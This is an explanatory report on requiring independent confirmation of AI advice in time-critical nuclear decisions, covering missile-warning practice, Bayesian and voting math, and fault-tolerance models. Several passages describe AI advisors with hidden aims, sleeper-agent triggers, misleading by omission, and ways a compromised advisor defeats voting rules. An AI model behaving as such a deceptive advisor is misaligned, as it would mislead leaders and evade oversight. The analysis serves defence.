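# Requiring independent confirmation of AI advice in time-critical strategic decisions

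## The problem of relying on one AI advisor in a crisis

A corroboration rule forbids a leader to take a given action until a set number of separate sources agree. US missile warning already uses such a rule, called dual phenomenology, which requires two types of sensor based on different physics to both detect an attack. One proposed safeguard would extend the idea to artificial intelligence. Leaders would need a second source, built separately by other people, to agree before they acted in a crisis on advice that an AI system helped produce.

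A leader with one advisor and ten minutes to decide cannot easily tell sound advice from advice that is mistaken, that an enemy has tampered with, or that serves an AI system's hidden aim. An advisor here is an AI system, or a person using one, that tells a decision-maker what is happening or what to do. A channel is the whole path from source to decision-maker: the sensor or document, the processing, the model, the analyst and the communications link. A rule requiring independent confirmation has to count channels rather than advisors, because two advisors may rely on most of the same path.

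### Minutes to act and no way back

A decision is strategic when it can settle the course of a war or the survival of a state and is hard to undo. It is time-critical when the chance to act will pass before anyone can check the facts in the usual way. A nuclear-armed state that detects incoming missiles faces an extreme case of both. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to the US coast might take half that. To fire before the warheads land, an option known as launch under attack, the United States would have to detect and assess the attack, consult, decide and launch within that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have under 10 minutes of it. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis adds that nobody else has to approve the order and that nobody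 can countermand it if the alarm turns out to be false.

The deadline is partly a choice, though. Missiles on submarines might survive a first strike, bombers can leave their bases early, and a president can decide to wait. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a proposal called "decide under attack" to make waiting a proper option, on the ground that haste creates unacceptable risks of failing to answer a real attack and of answering a false one. Lieutenant General Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders may have minutes in a launch-on-warning scenario and days or weeks in others. A rule that adds five minutes makes little difference when leaders have days, but may take more time than they have in a launch-on-warning scenario.

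Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster processing will give leaders some of those minutes back. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt it. A detector that scores very well in tests can still produce a rare false detection, and a single one could be enough to start a nuclear war, so people must check its alarms. Checking may use up whatever time the machine saved, depending largely on when the check begins. A second channel that runs continuously alongside the first gives its result at about the same moment, whereas a search for confirmation that starts only after the alarm uses up part of the president's ten minutes.

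### Three kinds of advice

Much of this process is secret, so it is hard to establish how much AI it already uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which records a workshop of 30 specialists, describes narrow AI tools that the US military has used for years in early warning and signals processing. It leaves open whether generative systems, the kind behind chatbots, have a place there too. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as AI. Shanahan also insists that ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems shape nuclear decisions, and that leaders may not know that AI contributed to what they are reading. For a corroboration rule, this matters more than the disagreement between the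 two accounts.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates military decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data and generate insights and recommendations. Current US doctrine divides the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act", and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) places AI mainly in the middle stage. A slightly different division works better for checking advice.

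The narrowest kind of AI advice classifies infrared or radar data with a label, such as "ballistic missile" or "no threat". A second kind summarises a situation using reports, intercepts and images. The third recommends an action, such as raising the alert level, boarding a ship or launching a strike. In practice, these kinds overlap. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe a cycle in which warning systems detect a launch, decision-support systems combine that detection with other intelligence to weigh courses of action, and targeting systems reorder their priorities to match. If the initial label is wrong, all the later steps rely on that error.

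A missile launch leaves traces that different instruments can detect, such as heat for a satellite and an echo for a radar. A summary can also be checked, in two ways. A reader can compare it with the original documents, or look for a separate source, such as a port record or a photograph, to see whether the documents are true. Only the second check can protect against forged documents.

Staff can check the factual premises of a recommendation, but the rest is forecast and preference. A recommendation to strike now depends on how the adversary would respond to a strike or to restraint, and on how much risk the leader will accept in each case. Nobody can verify the forecast before acting, and afterwards only one of the two outcomes happens, so they can never be compared. The leader's preference about risk is not a matter of fact. A second advisor that agrees therefore adds another judgment,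 which is useful only to the extent that it was reached for different reasons. Agreement is also harder to define for advisors than for sensors. Two sensors either both detect a launch or they do not, whereas two advisors might both favour force but disagree on the target, weapon and timing.

There is also little track record for grading such judgments. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that there is little data from nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, think the same shortage pushes developers towards large language models, and they cite several studies and war games in which such models showed a potential to contribute to escalation. If two models share that tendency, they may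 both recommend an escalatory step, and their agreement will reassure the leader.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried less about outputs that people can validate without time pressure than about outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can validate. That distinction is sensible, but it combines two separate problems, a lack of time and a lack of evidence. Extra time lets staff confirm a sensor reading or reread the documents behind a summary. It helps much less with checking a recommendation, because the missing facts are about events that haven't happened yet.

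### Error, tampering and hidden aims

An AI advisor can be wrong even when no adversary has interfered with it. According to CNN's account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a chatbot misidentified a cargo and US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel. Messmer warns that operators in a crisis may have too little time or information to challenge a wrong output.

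An adversary can falsify the information an AI system receives without tampering with the system itself. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Shanahan describes faked recordings of senior officials and disinformation designed to distort warning indicators. An adversary can also corrupt the data the system learns from. Su and colleagues note that this can skew the system's advice and that the system's opacity makes the result more dangerous.

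Hidden aims are the least familiar of the three. An AI system may pursue a goal that differs from the one its operators think they gave it. The Federation of American Scientists lists AI agents that follow their instructions on paper while defeating the purpose, and "sleeper agents", which appear harmless until a hidden trigger switches them to harmful behaviour. An attacker plants the sleeper agent's trigger, so this case overlaps with tampering. The term "compromised advisor" therefore covers any advisor whose output serves a purpose other than its operators', whether because of tampering, poisoned training data or hidden aims.

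Requiring independent confirmation can catch honest errors but may do little about deliberate attacks or hidden aims. Two differently built systems have no particular reason to make the same mistake at the same time, so comparing them will expose many mistakes. But an adversary who knows the rule has every reason to make both systems err together, and the easiest way is to attack whatever they share. A single forged document is enough if both systems read it, even if both report its contents accurately. A system with hidden aims could give good advice through years of exercises and depart from it only in a real crisis, so a long record of agreement with other advisors would prove little. It could also mislead without saying anything false. For example, a summary that omits the one reassuring report would pass a line-by-line comparison of facts and still push a leader towards war.

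### What voting rules trade away

A false alarm is a report of a threat that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to report a real one. Nuclear command systems must meet a similar pair of demands, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes as the "always/never" requirement: forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and must never launch without one or by accident. The parallel is loose because always/never concerns orders rather than warnings, but in both cases guarding against one failure tends to make the other more likely.

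Voting rules make the trade-off explicit. A two-of-two rule permits action only if both channels report the threat, while a two-of-three rule requires reports from at least two of three channels.

| Rule | A false alarm gets through when | A miss occurs when | One compromised advisor, acting alone, can |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | that channel errs | that channel errs | force or block action |
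| Two-of-two | both channels err together | either channel errs | block action |
| Two-of-three | any two channels err together | any two channels err together | do neither, unless the other two disagree |

Moving from one channel to two-of-two reduces false alarms but increases misses, since either channel can now block a justified response by failing to confirm it. If misses are rare, they become about twice as common as with a single channel. Adding a third channel and requiring any two to agree prevents most of these additional misses, because the other two can still confirm when one fails. But a two-of-three system costs more to build and lets through roughly three times as many false alarms as two-of-two, because three pairs of channels can now err together instead of one. False alarms may still be very rare. All of these estimates assume that the channels err independently.

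The last column shows how well each voting rule protects against a compromised advisor. Under two-of-two, the advisor cannot start a war unless the other channel errs or is also compromised, but it can prevent a response by reporting nothing. Under two-of-three, it can do neither if the other two channels agree. When they disagree, which is most likely when the evidence is ambiguous, the compromised advisor has the deciding vote.

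How such a rule handles a missed deadline and which actions it covers matter as much as the number of votes it requires. An attacker could block a response just by cutting a cable if a channel's silence counts as "no threat", or get around the rule just by causing a delay if it lapses when time runs out. The rule could also be limited to actions that can't be reversed. Leaders could send up bombers, which can be recalled, on a warning from one channel, and still require two channels to agree before launching missiles, which can't be recalled.

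### Layers of independence

Two channels are independent only to the extent that no single fault or adversary can affect both. They may use separate components at one layer but share them at another. The layers that matter are the sensor, the data, the model, the model's developer, its host and the analyst.

Missile warning is the clearest example of partial separation. According to Saltini and colleagues, a US alert requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems, such as a satellite and a ground radar. Software in central hubs then combines their readings into one picture and compares it with intelligence databases, so both sensors' readings pass through the same software before reaching the president. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to take on more of this work to reduce false alarms. It may reduce them, but a fault in the AI would affect the readings from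 both sensors at once.

The data layer includes both what a system learned from and what it reads on the day. Two models that learned from much the same text may have the same gaps, and two that receive the same false report will both repeat it. In the model layer, products with different names may run on the same underlying model. The maker matters because a company applies the same training methods and policies to everything it sells. Desmarais (2026), in *AI on the battlefield*, reported that the Pentagon cancelled its contract with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and turned to its competitor OpenAI. A change of supplier like this adds a second channel only if both suppliers stay in service.

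A system's host is the computers and networks it runs on. Cortino and Murphy observe that US nuclear communications increasingly rely on internet-like networks and digital services, some of which may be unproven in wartime conditions. An intruder who controls a host shared by two models could alter the output of both, even if the models have nothing else in common.

An analyst's second opinion isn't independent if the analyst put the question to the same chatbot. People overlook this layer most easily because a human opinion seems independent. Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. A corroboration rule could hardly work without similar disclosure, since nobody can count independent channels without knowing what went into each.

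Different failures require separating different layers. A second sensor exposes a faulty one but doesn't help if a poisoned model reads both. Adding a model from a second company offers some protection against a hidden flaw in the first company's model, but none against a forged document that both models accept. Fully separating all six layers would be expensive, and it may be impossible because there are few leading AI companies and few sources of secret intelligence.

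No published study appears to have tested a rule requiring leaders to independently confirm AI advice in a crisis, so the arguments for and against such a rule rest on work done for other purposes. Mathematicians have studied when agreement among fallible witnesses should raise confidence. Warning officers wrote confirmation rules for satellites and radars, which can malfunction but don't try to deceive. Investigators have reconstructed individual false alarms to explain what went wrong, though only the cases that became public can be studied. Software engineers had separate teams write the same program to see whether the versions would fail on the same inputs. AI researchers have measured how often different models give the same wrong answer, mostly on test questions, and have planted hidden behaviour in models to see whether other models detect it. Psychologists have studied automation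 bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than its reliability warrants, mostly in people with far less at stake than a president.

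## What agreement between advisors proves, in theory

Agreement between two advisors is good evidence only if they would rarely be wrong together. Probability theory can be used to calculate the chance that an attack is real when both advisors report one, given how often each errs and how often their errors coincide.

### One report, then two

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

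odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of an attack are the probability that one is under way divided by the probability that none is. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence during an attack divided by the probability of seeing it when there is no attack.

In an imaginary warning system, the prior chance of an attack (the chance before any report comes in) is 1 in 100,000. Each channel detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 quiet cases. A report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.001, or 950. Multiplying the prior odds by 950 gives odds of about 0.0095, so one report makes an attack about 0.9% likely. The probability is this low because quiet cases vastly outnumber attacks. In 100 million cases, the channel would report 950 of the 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms.

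If a second channel also reports an attack, and its errors are independent of the first channel's, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 950, to about 9 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. Nearly all the value of a corroboration rule comes from this increase from 0.9% to 90%.

Independence here means what statisticians call conditional independence. Two channels are independent if someone who already knows whether an attack is under way can't predict one channel's report any better by seeing the other's. Two good channels will still often agree, because both respond to real attacks.

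The prior probability of an attack matters as much as the channels do. If tension has raised it to 1 in 1,000, a single report brings it to about 49% and two independent reports to 99.9%. Unlike a radar, an AI model that summarises the situation has information about the tension and may report a likely attack mainly because of it. A leader who has already raised the prior because of the tension would then count the same evidence twice.

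### Misses and majorities

Under a two-of-two rule, both channels must detect the attack. This happens in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of cases, so the rule misses 9.75% of attacks, compared with 5% for one channel. A two-of-three rule misses an attack only when at least two channels miss it, which happens in 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, of cases. The figures for both rules assume that the channels miss attacks independently.

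The third channel has a less obvious drawback. A two-of-three rule permits action when two channels report an attack and the third doesn't, but the third channel's silence is evidence against an attack, since a working channel reports 95% of real attacks. Including that evidence lowers the chance of an attack from 90% to about 31%. A leader who hears only that the two-of-three rule was met can't tell this case from a unanimous one.

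The general theory of such votes goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It assumes an odd number n of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then the sum, for every k from (n+1)/2 up to n, of

C(n,k) × pᵏ × (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

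where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If p is above one half, the majority does better than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as n grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse and approaches certain error. For three voters the sum simplifies to p²(3−2p), which Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, uses to find the chance that most of three separately written programs are free of faults. Three advisors who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and five do so 84% of the time. With advisors who are right only 40% of the time, the figures are 35% and 32%.

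Condorcet's theorem suits attack warnings poorly unless analysts apply it separately to cases with and without an attack. If one case in 100,000 were an attack, an advisor that never reported one would be right in the other 99,999 and still be useless. The theorem suits recommendations even less, because it requires a correct option, and a decision about whether to strike may not have one that anyone can identify, even afterwards. It also requires p, each advisor's chance of being right, to exceed one half. Advisors who are usually right may all fall below that in an unfamiliar type of crisis, where adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

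### Errors that channels share

Engineers who design safety equipment have long known that duplicate parts can fail together. The simplest way they account for this is the beta-factor model, which *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) applies to oil and gas installations. The model divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1−β)λ, and a part from causes shared with the other components, βλ. In its simplest form, a shared cause makes every component fail at once.

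The same division works for false alarms. If each channel gives a false alarm with probability p, and a fraction β of those alarms come from a shared cause, the probability that both channels give one is

βp + ((1−β)p)²

If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is one tenth, both channels are wrong in about 1 case in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if they were independent. This lowers the likelihood ratio of two agreeing reports from about 900,000 to about 9,000, and the chance of an attack given those reports from 90% to 8%.

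| What the leader sees | Real attacks, per 100 million cases | False alarms, per 100 million cases | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 950 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Two reports, independent errors | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Two reports, a tenth of false alarms shared | 900 | 10,080 | 8% |
| Three reports, a tenth of false alarms shared by all | 860 | 10,000 | 8% |

Adding a third channel with the same weakness doesn't help, as the last row shows. However many such channels agree, the shared cause still produces 10,000 false alarms for every 1,000 attacks, so the chance of an attack can't rise above about 9%. Raising it further requires removing the shared cause or adding a channel that it doesn't affect.

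A tenth is a reasonable guess. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and recommended β values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. They recommended 15% for both gas and fire detectors, where an industry handbook had used 7%. Those figures cover detectors that would have failed to respond, so they are a guide to shared misses rather than shared false alarms. If 15% of misses in the imaginary warning system were shared, the two-of-three rule would miss about 1.3% of attacks instead of 0.7%. The two-of-two rule's miss rate would fall slightly, from 9.75% to about 9.1%, because two channels that miss the same attack block only one response.

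The beta factor is crude, since many shared causes disable only some channels. US nuclear regulators mostly use the finer alpha-factor model, which estimates the chance that a failure involves exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also separate these estimates by cause in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. For one group of motor-driven pumps, they put the chance that a failure involves two pumps at about 1% overall, but at about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as heat or vibration. No single β therefore describes a pair of channels, because the chance that a failure affects both depends on its cause.

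### Hard cases and different methods

Channels can also fail together without sharing any component, because some cases are so hard that anyone who builds a system to handle them is likely to get them wrong. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this mathematically for separately written computer programs. It defines θ(x) as the proportion of all the programs developers might have written that would fail on input x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function. The model assumes that inputs arrive at random from normal use and that two teams work without influencing each other, which amounts to drawing two programs at random from the same pool.

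On any given input the two programs fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Across all inputs, though, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what we would expect if the programs failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when every input is equally hard, which almost never happens. When one program fails, that suggests the input was hard, which makes the other program more likely than usual to fail on it too.

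Suppose that in the imaginary warning system, one quiet case in 2,500 looks so much like an attack that each channel has an even chance of reporting one. In the rest, each channel gives a false alarm 8 times in 10,000. Each channel's overall false-alarm rate is still 1 in 1,000, but both now err together in about 1 case in 10,000, and almost all of these are cases that look like attacks. Two agreeing reports once again make an attack only 8% likely. The channels share no cable, model or supplier, so looking for a shared component would not reveal the problem.

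*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two randomly chosen programs fail together 0.37% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only about 0.003% of the time. A second program still helps, but it removes about a third of the failures rather than nearly all of them. Knight and Leveson's (1986) experiment with 27 separately written programs also found joint failures well above the independent rate.

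Eckhardt and Lee extend the model to majority votes by calculating Condorcet's sum for each input, with θ(x) as the chance of error, and averaging over inputs. Using a spread of difficulty that they thought reasonable, and programs that fail on 2 inputs in 10,000, they found that a majority vote needs 17 programs to fail less than once in a billion inputs, while the independence formula gives five. They also constructed cases in which adding programs eventually makes the vote less reliable, because more than half of all possible programs fail on some inputs, and a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on those inputs. Their spreads of difficulty were hypothetical, so the 17 illustrates how large the error from assuming independence can be, but doesn't predict how many advisors a government would need.

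The assumption that inputs arrive at random matters more in a conflict than in engineering. An adversary who wants to cause a false alarm can deliberately create a hard case, which would otherwise occur once in 2,500 inputs. In the example, both channels report an attack in a quarter of the hard cases, so a deception that reliably produced a hard case would fool both about one time in four, compared with 1 in 10,000 in ordinary use.

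Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, offer a partial way out. They allow the two teams to use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance of a joint failure becomes

(average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Two versions built by different methods can therefore, in theory, fail together less often than independent versions would. Suppose that each channel in the warning system has its own hard cases, still one in 2,500, none of which are hard for the other channel. Joint false alarms fall to slightly under 1 in a million, and two agreeing reports make an attack about 90% likely again. This is the mathematical argument for pairing an infrared sensor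 with a radar, or a language model with something that isn't one.

Bishop describes a real pair of program faults that behaved in this way. One fault could only produce a wrong "1" and the other only a wrong "0", so the two never coincided. Other fault pairs in the same set of programs coincided far more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warn against choosing a second advisor just because it is different. If its method is much less reliable, the mixed pair can be worse than two advisors built by the better method. In two-of-three systems, diversity can be harmful even when all the methods are equally reliable on average.

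Both models assume that the teams work in complete isolation, which rarely happens. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) drops this assumption. When something influences both teams, such as an ambiguous specification, the two versions are no longer independent even on a single known input, and the model needs an additional covariance term for each input. That term usually makes shared failures more likely, but contact between the teams can still help. Correcting an error in the specification for both teams makes them more alike but removes a fault that both might have had. The developers of two AI advisors face the same choice when one discovers a pattern that causes false alarms. Telling the other developer makes the two systems less separate but probably makes the pair safer.

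### How many advisors are really there?

A common shortcut expresses correlated errors as an effective number of advisors:

n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Here n is the actual number of advisors and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates, where the average of n equally good estimates with correlation r is exactly as precise as the average of the smaller number of independent estimates the formula gives. With r at 0.5, ten advisors count as 1.8, and no number of advisors can count as more than two, because the formula has a ceiling of 1/r. Researchers have begun to measure r for pairs of AI models, which makes the shortcut tempting.

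For rare alarms, the formula greatly overstates the value of a second advisor. When the two channels share a tenth of their false alarms, r is about 0.1 and the formula counts them as 1.8 independent advisors. Evidence worth 1.8 independent reports would make an attack about 72% likely, but the true figure is 8%. An occasional shared error has little effect on an average, but it undermines a corroboration rule, which depends entirely on how rarely both channels are wrong at once. Bishop's dependency factor is a better measure for such a rule. It divides the actual rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts, so a value of 1 means independence. In this example it is about 100.

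### When one advisor lies

The analysis so far assumes that advisors err by accident, but a compromised advisor can choose its answer. Under a two-of-two rule, it can block every warning by staying silent. It can also report an attack every time, so that the honest channel's false alarms, which occur at the usual rate of 1 in 1,000, all get through. Constant reports of an attack harm the leader's judgment more than they harm the rule, because a leader who believes that two independent channels have agreed will put the chance of an attack at 90% when the evidence supports only 0.9%.

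Under a two-of-three rule, if a compromised advisor always reports an attack, a mistake by either of the two honest channels is enough to cause a false alarm. That happens in about 0.2% of quiet cases, twice the false-alarm rate of a single honest channel used alone. A real saboteur would lie more selectively to avoid discovery, but can't push the rate any higher without affecting the honest channels. If the compromised advisor always stays silent, both honest channels must report an attack for the system to confirm it, and the system misses 9.75% of attacks.

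| Rule | False alarms, all honest | False alarms, one advisor always reports an attack | Misses, all honest | Misses, one advisor always silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | every case | 5% | 100% |
| Two-of-two | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.75% | 100% |
| Two-of-three | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.7% | 9.75% |
| Three-of-five | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 170,000 | 0.1% | 1.4% |

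These figures assume that the honest channels err independently. The familiar rule that 2f+1 voters can withstand f liars holds only if f counts honest errors as well as lies. With three voters and one liar, the two honest voters win if they give the same correct answer, but a correct result is not guaranteed if one of them is mistaken. Surviving one liar and one honest mistake takes five voters and three matching votes, as in the last row. Five separate channels are a demanding requirement, because it is hard to separate even two at every layer.

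The 2f+1 rule also assumes that one person, or one device that everyone trusts, receives all the votes directly. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that when several parties must instead reach the same decision by passing messages to each other, agreement takes at least 3f+1 participants, so that more than two-thirds are honest. More participants are needed because a liar can tell different parties different things.

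Suppose a radar site reports to two command posts, which then tell each other what they received. The first post received "attack", but the second says it received "quiet". The first post can't tell whether the second post is lying or the radar site sent conflicting reports. It must trust the radar site in case the second post is lying, so it prepares for an attack in both situations. By the same reasoning, if the radar site is the liar, the honest second post trusts the "quiet" it received, and the two posts act on opposite beliefs. Adding a third command post solves this problem. Each post tells the others what the radar site reported, then adopts the majority of the three reports. An honest radar site's report outvotes one lying post, and if the radar site is lying, the honest posts all see the same three reports and reach the same decision.

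Signatures that nobody can forge remove the requirement that more than two-thirds of participants be honest. If the radar site signed two conflicting reports, the signatures would prove that the site was at fault. Lamport and colleagues show that, with such signatures, honest participants can agree however many liars there are. A president who hears each advisor directly needs 2f+1 advisors to tolerate f faulty ones. Allied governments or dispersed headquarters that must act alike need 3f+1 participants unless they can authenticate every message.

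Neither result makes the shared report true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may provide meaningless values, and that their method guarantees only that everyone uses the same value. They therefore recommend that a missile defence system have several radars as well as several computers. They also argue that a few traitors can swing a decision only when the loyal generals are almost equally divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That may be fair for a battle plan, but it is wrong for a warning system, because if two honest channels disagree, one of them is wrong about whether missiles are in the air.

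### The missing number

The results of these formulas depend mostly on how often the channels fail together, which can't be calculated from the formulas themselves. In the worked example, two agreeing reports make an attack 90% likely if the channels share no false alarms and 8% likely if they share a tenth. To reach even odds, they must share fewer than about one false alarm in 125. Nobody can establish a figure that small by reasoning about how separately two teams worked. Littlewood and colleagues draw the same conclusion for software. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, developers can't assume that both will fail on the same demand only once in a million, so they have to measure the pair itself.

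Measuring how often two good channels err together is slow, because they rarely do. To be 95% confident that two reports mean at least even odds of an attack, analysts would need to see around 330 false alarms from one channel with none repeated by the other. If a channel gives 1 false alarm per 1,000 cases without an attack, that takes about 330,000 such cases, or 38 years at one an hour. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model is no easier to estimate, because that would take many independently built versions of the same system, and a government will have two or three.

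Nuclear engineers can count real shared failures across many similar plants, but these events are becoming rarer. Ma and colleagues report 164 in the US database for 1997–2001 and 13 for 2017–2020, and they expect the decline to make estimates harder. Their work on digital control systems is unfinished. AI advisors have no comparable record, and developers replace the models too often to build one.

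A long record would still cover only the conditions in which the channels had operated. Littlewood and colleagues stress that reliability figures apply only to environments with the same mix of cases. Peacetime cases are almost all quiet and easy, whereas a crisis brings unusual military movements, damaged sensors and deliberate deception. Two advisors are most likely to be wrong together in those crisis cases.

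## Confirmation rules in missile warning and proposals for AI

SI 534-16 is the most detailed public account of how the United States confirms a missile attack. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the country's nuclear forces, issued the instruction in September 2011. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) reviews the 111-page document, which Hayes's research group, the Nautilus Institute, obtained in redacted form in 2018. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, though Hayes thinks its basic design still holds. The instruction gives less support to a strict corroboration rule than other descriptions of US practice suggest.

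### From a heat signature to a warning

Strategic Command divides warning into three steps. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of auroras, solar glare, interference and known satellites. If something in that background looks enough like a launch, the sensor system or its operator can report it to the command centres. Discrimination means working out, from features such as location and direction of travel, whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means telling the command centres what has happened, when and where, over a computer link or by voice. Staff can adjust the balance between performance and anomalous reports at each step, but Strategic Command accepts that some will always get through.

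None of these definitions mentions a second sensor. Dual phenomenology appears instead in a readiness measure called warning coverage, which describes how well the system could detect a missile launch by both infrared and radar. Managers rate each sensor network green if it covers at least 75% of the threat area, yellow if it covers 25% to just under 75%, and red if it covers less. If the infrared and radar networks each covered 75% of the area but missed different parts, both would be rated green, but only half the area would be covered by both.

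Other authors describe a firmer rule that requires detection by two independent sensor systems. Saltini and colleagues present this as a condition for raising an alert, and Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, present it as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. But Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, describe a process in which a warning of medium or high confidence is enough to convene the president and advisers. The president can then order a launch before anyone has confirmed whether the attack is real.

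These accounts may describe different stages of one process. A second sensor probably raises commanders' confidence in a warning, and a warning without one may never reach the president. But no published rule appears to forbid a president from acting on a single channel, as a corroboration rule would. Dual phenomenology is therefore a good precedent for building two channels and comparing them, but it offers only weak support for binding the person who decides.

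Strategic Command has dealt more thoroughly with the simpler problem of counting one report twice. Sensor data travel over both a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy when it arrives. If a regional warning crew reports the same missile under two track numbers, it must cancel one of them and correct the record by voice. Two AI summaries of the same intercepted message create the same problem, but they have no shared track number to show that they come from one source.

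A second sensor of the same type also adds less than it seems to. For regional warning, a green rating requires two satellites to watch the whole area from different angles, which helps crews locate and identify a missile. But both satellites detect heat, so a heat source that resembles a rocket could mislead both. Radar avoids that weakness, and so do the nuclear-explosion sensors discussed in *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks article by Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on them. A nuclear flash at the end of an infrared track would leave no doubt about the attack, but it would come too late for launch under attack because the first warhead would already have exploded.

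### Warning that puts speed first

US commanders overseas have adopted a different standard, which the military calls "assured" warning. It accepts more false reports in return for speed, because short-range missiles arrive so soon. The first crew to detect a launch opens a voice conference and names the nearest country and, where local plans call for it, the areas at risk. Staff at the Missile Warning Center then work out whether the event is real, pass on a worst-case picture and point out anything they know to be false. Checking after the alarm is sensible when the main response is to take shelter, because a false alarm then does little harm.

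Strategic warning, which could lead to nuclear retaliation, has to be "unambiguous" as well as timely. Hayes doubts that real information is ever that clear, and calls the assumption that it can be "often misleading if not delusional". He also points out that regional and strategic warning use the same satellites and ground stations, so a fault in them could affect both. Regional crews may also pass on a false report that was reasonable to tolerate for their own purposes, which could then alarm people who need a much higher standard.

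In the regional system, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The second action guards only against accidental release, since the same person takes both. Even so, commanders may drop it when a mistaken report would do the most harm, and they would be similarly tempted to drop a confirmation rule for AI advice.

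### How much of the half hour confirmation uses

The United States adopted launch under attack in 1979. Planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos, and the command posts that controlled them, before anyone could order a response. According to Falcone and colleagues, the launch sequence takes at least five minutes. The table combines that figure with flight times from the Congressional Research Service and an assumed eight minutes for the president to decide, in line with estimates of under ten.

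| Minutes | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a submarine near the US coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Launch sequence | 5 | 5 |
| Left for everything else | 25 | 10 |
| Left for detection, confirmation, assessment and briefing, if the president takes 8 | 17 | 2 |

No public source gives a figure for how long confirmation alone takes. The military probably has one, since Hayes believes that the redacted performance measures in SI 534-16 include the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology. The only published limit on an operator's assessment, under two minutes, comes from a fictional scene that opens an article by Falcone and colleagues.

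A satellite can see a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, but the curve of the Earth hides a distant missile from radar until it has climbed high enough, so radar confirmation can't come immediately. If the radar track came eight minutes after the satellite report, confirmation would take up about a third of the 25 minutes. Officers could use that time to assess the satellite data and get the president to a telephone. A confirmation rule would therefore delay a decision only if the president were ready to act before the second report arrived. It may cause no delay for a missile from Russian territory, but for one from a nearby submarine, almost any delay would rule out launching under attack.

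### Russian and Chinese practice

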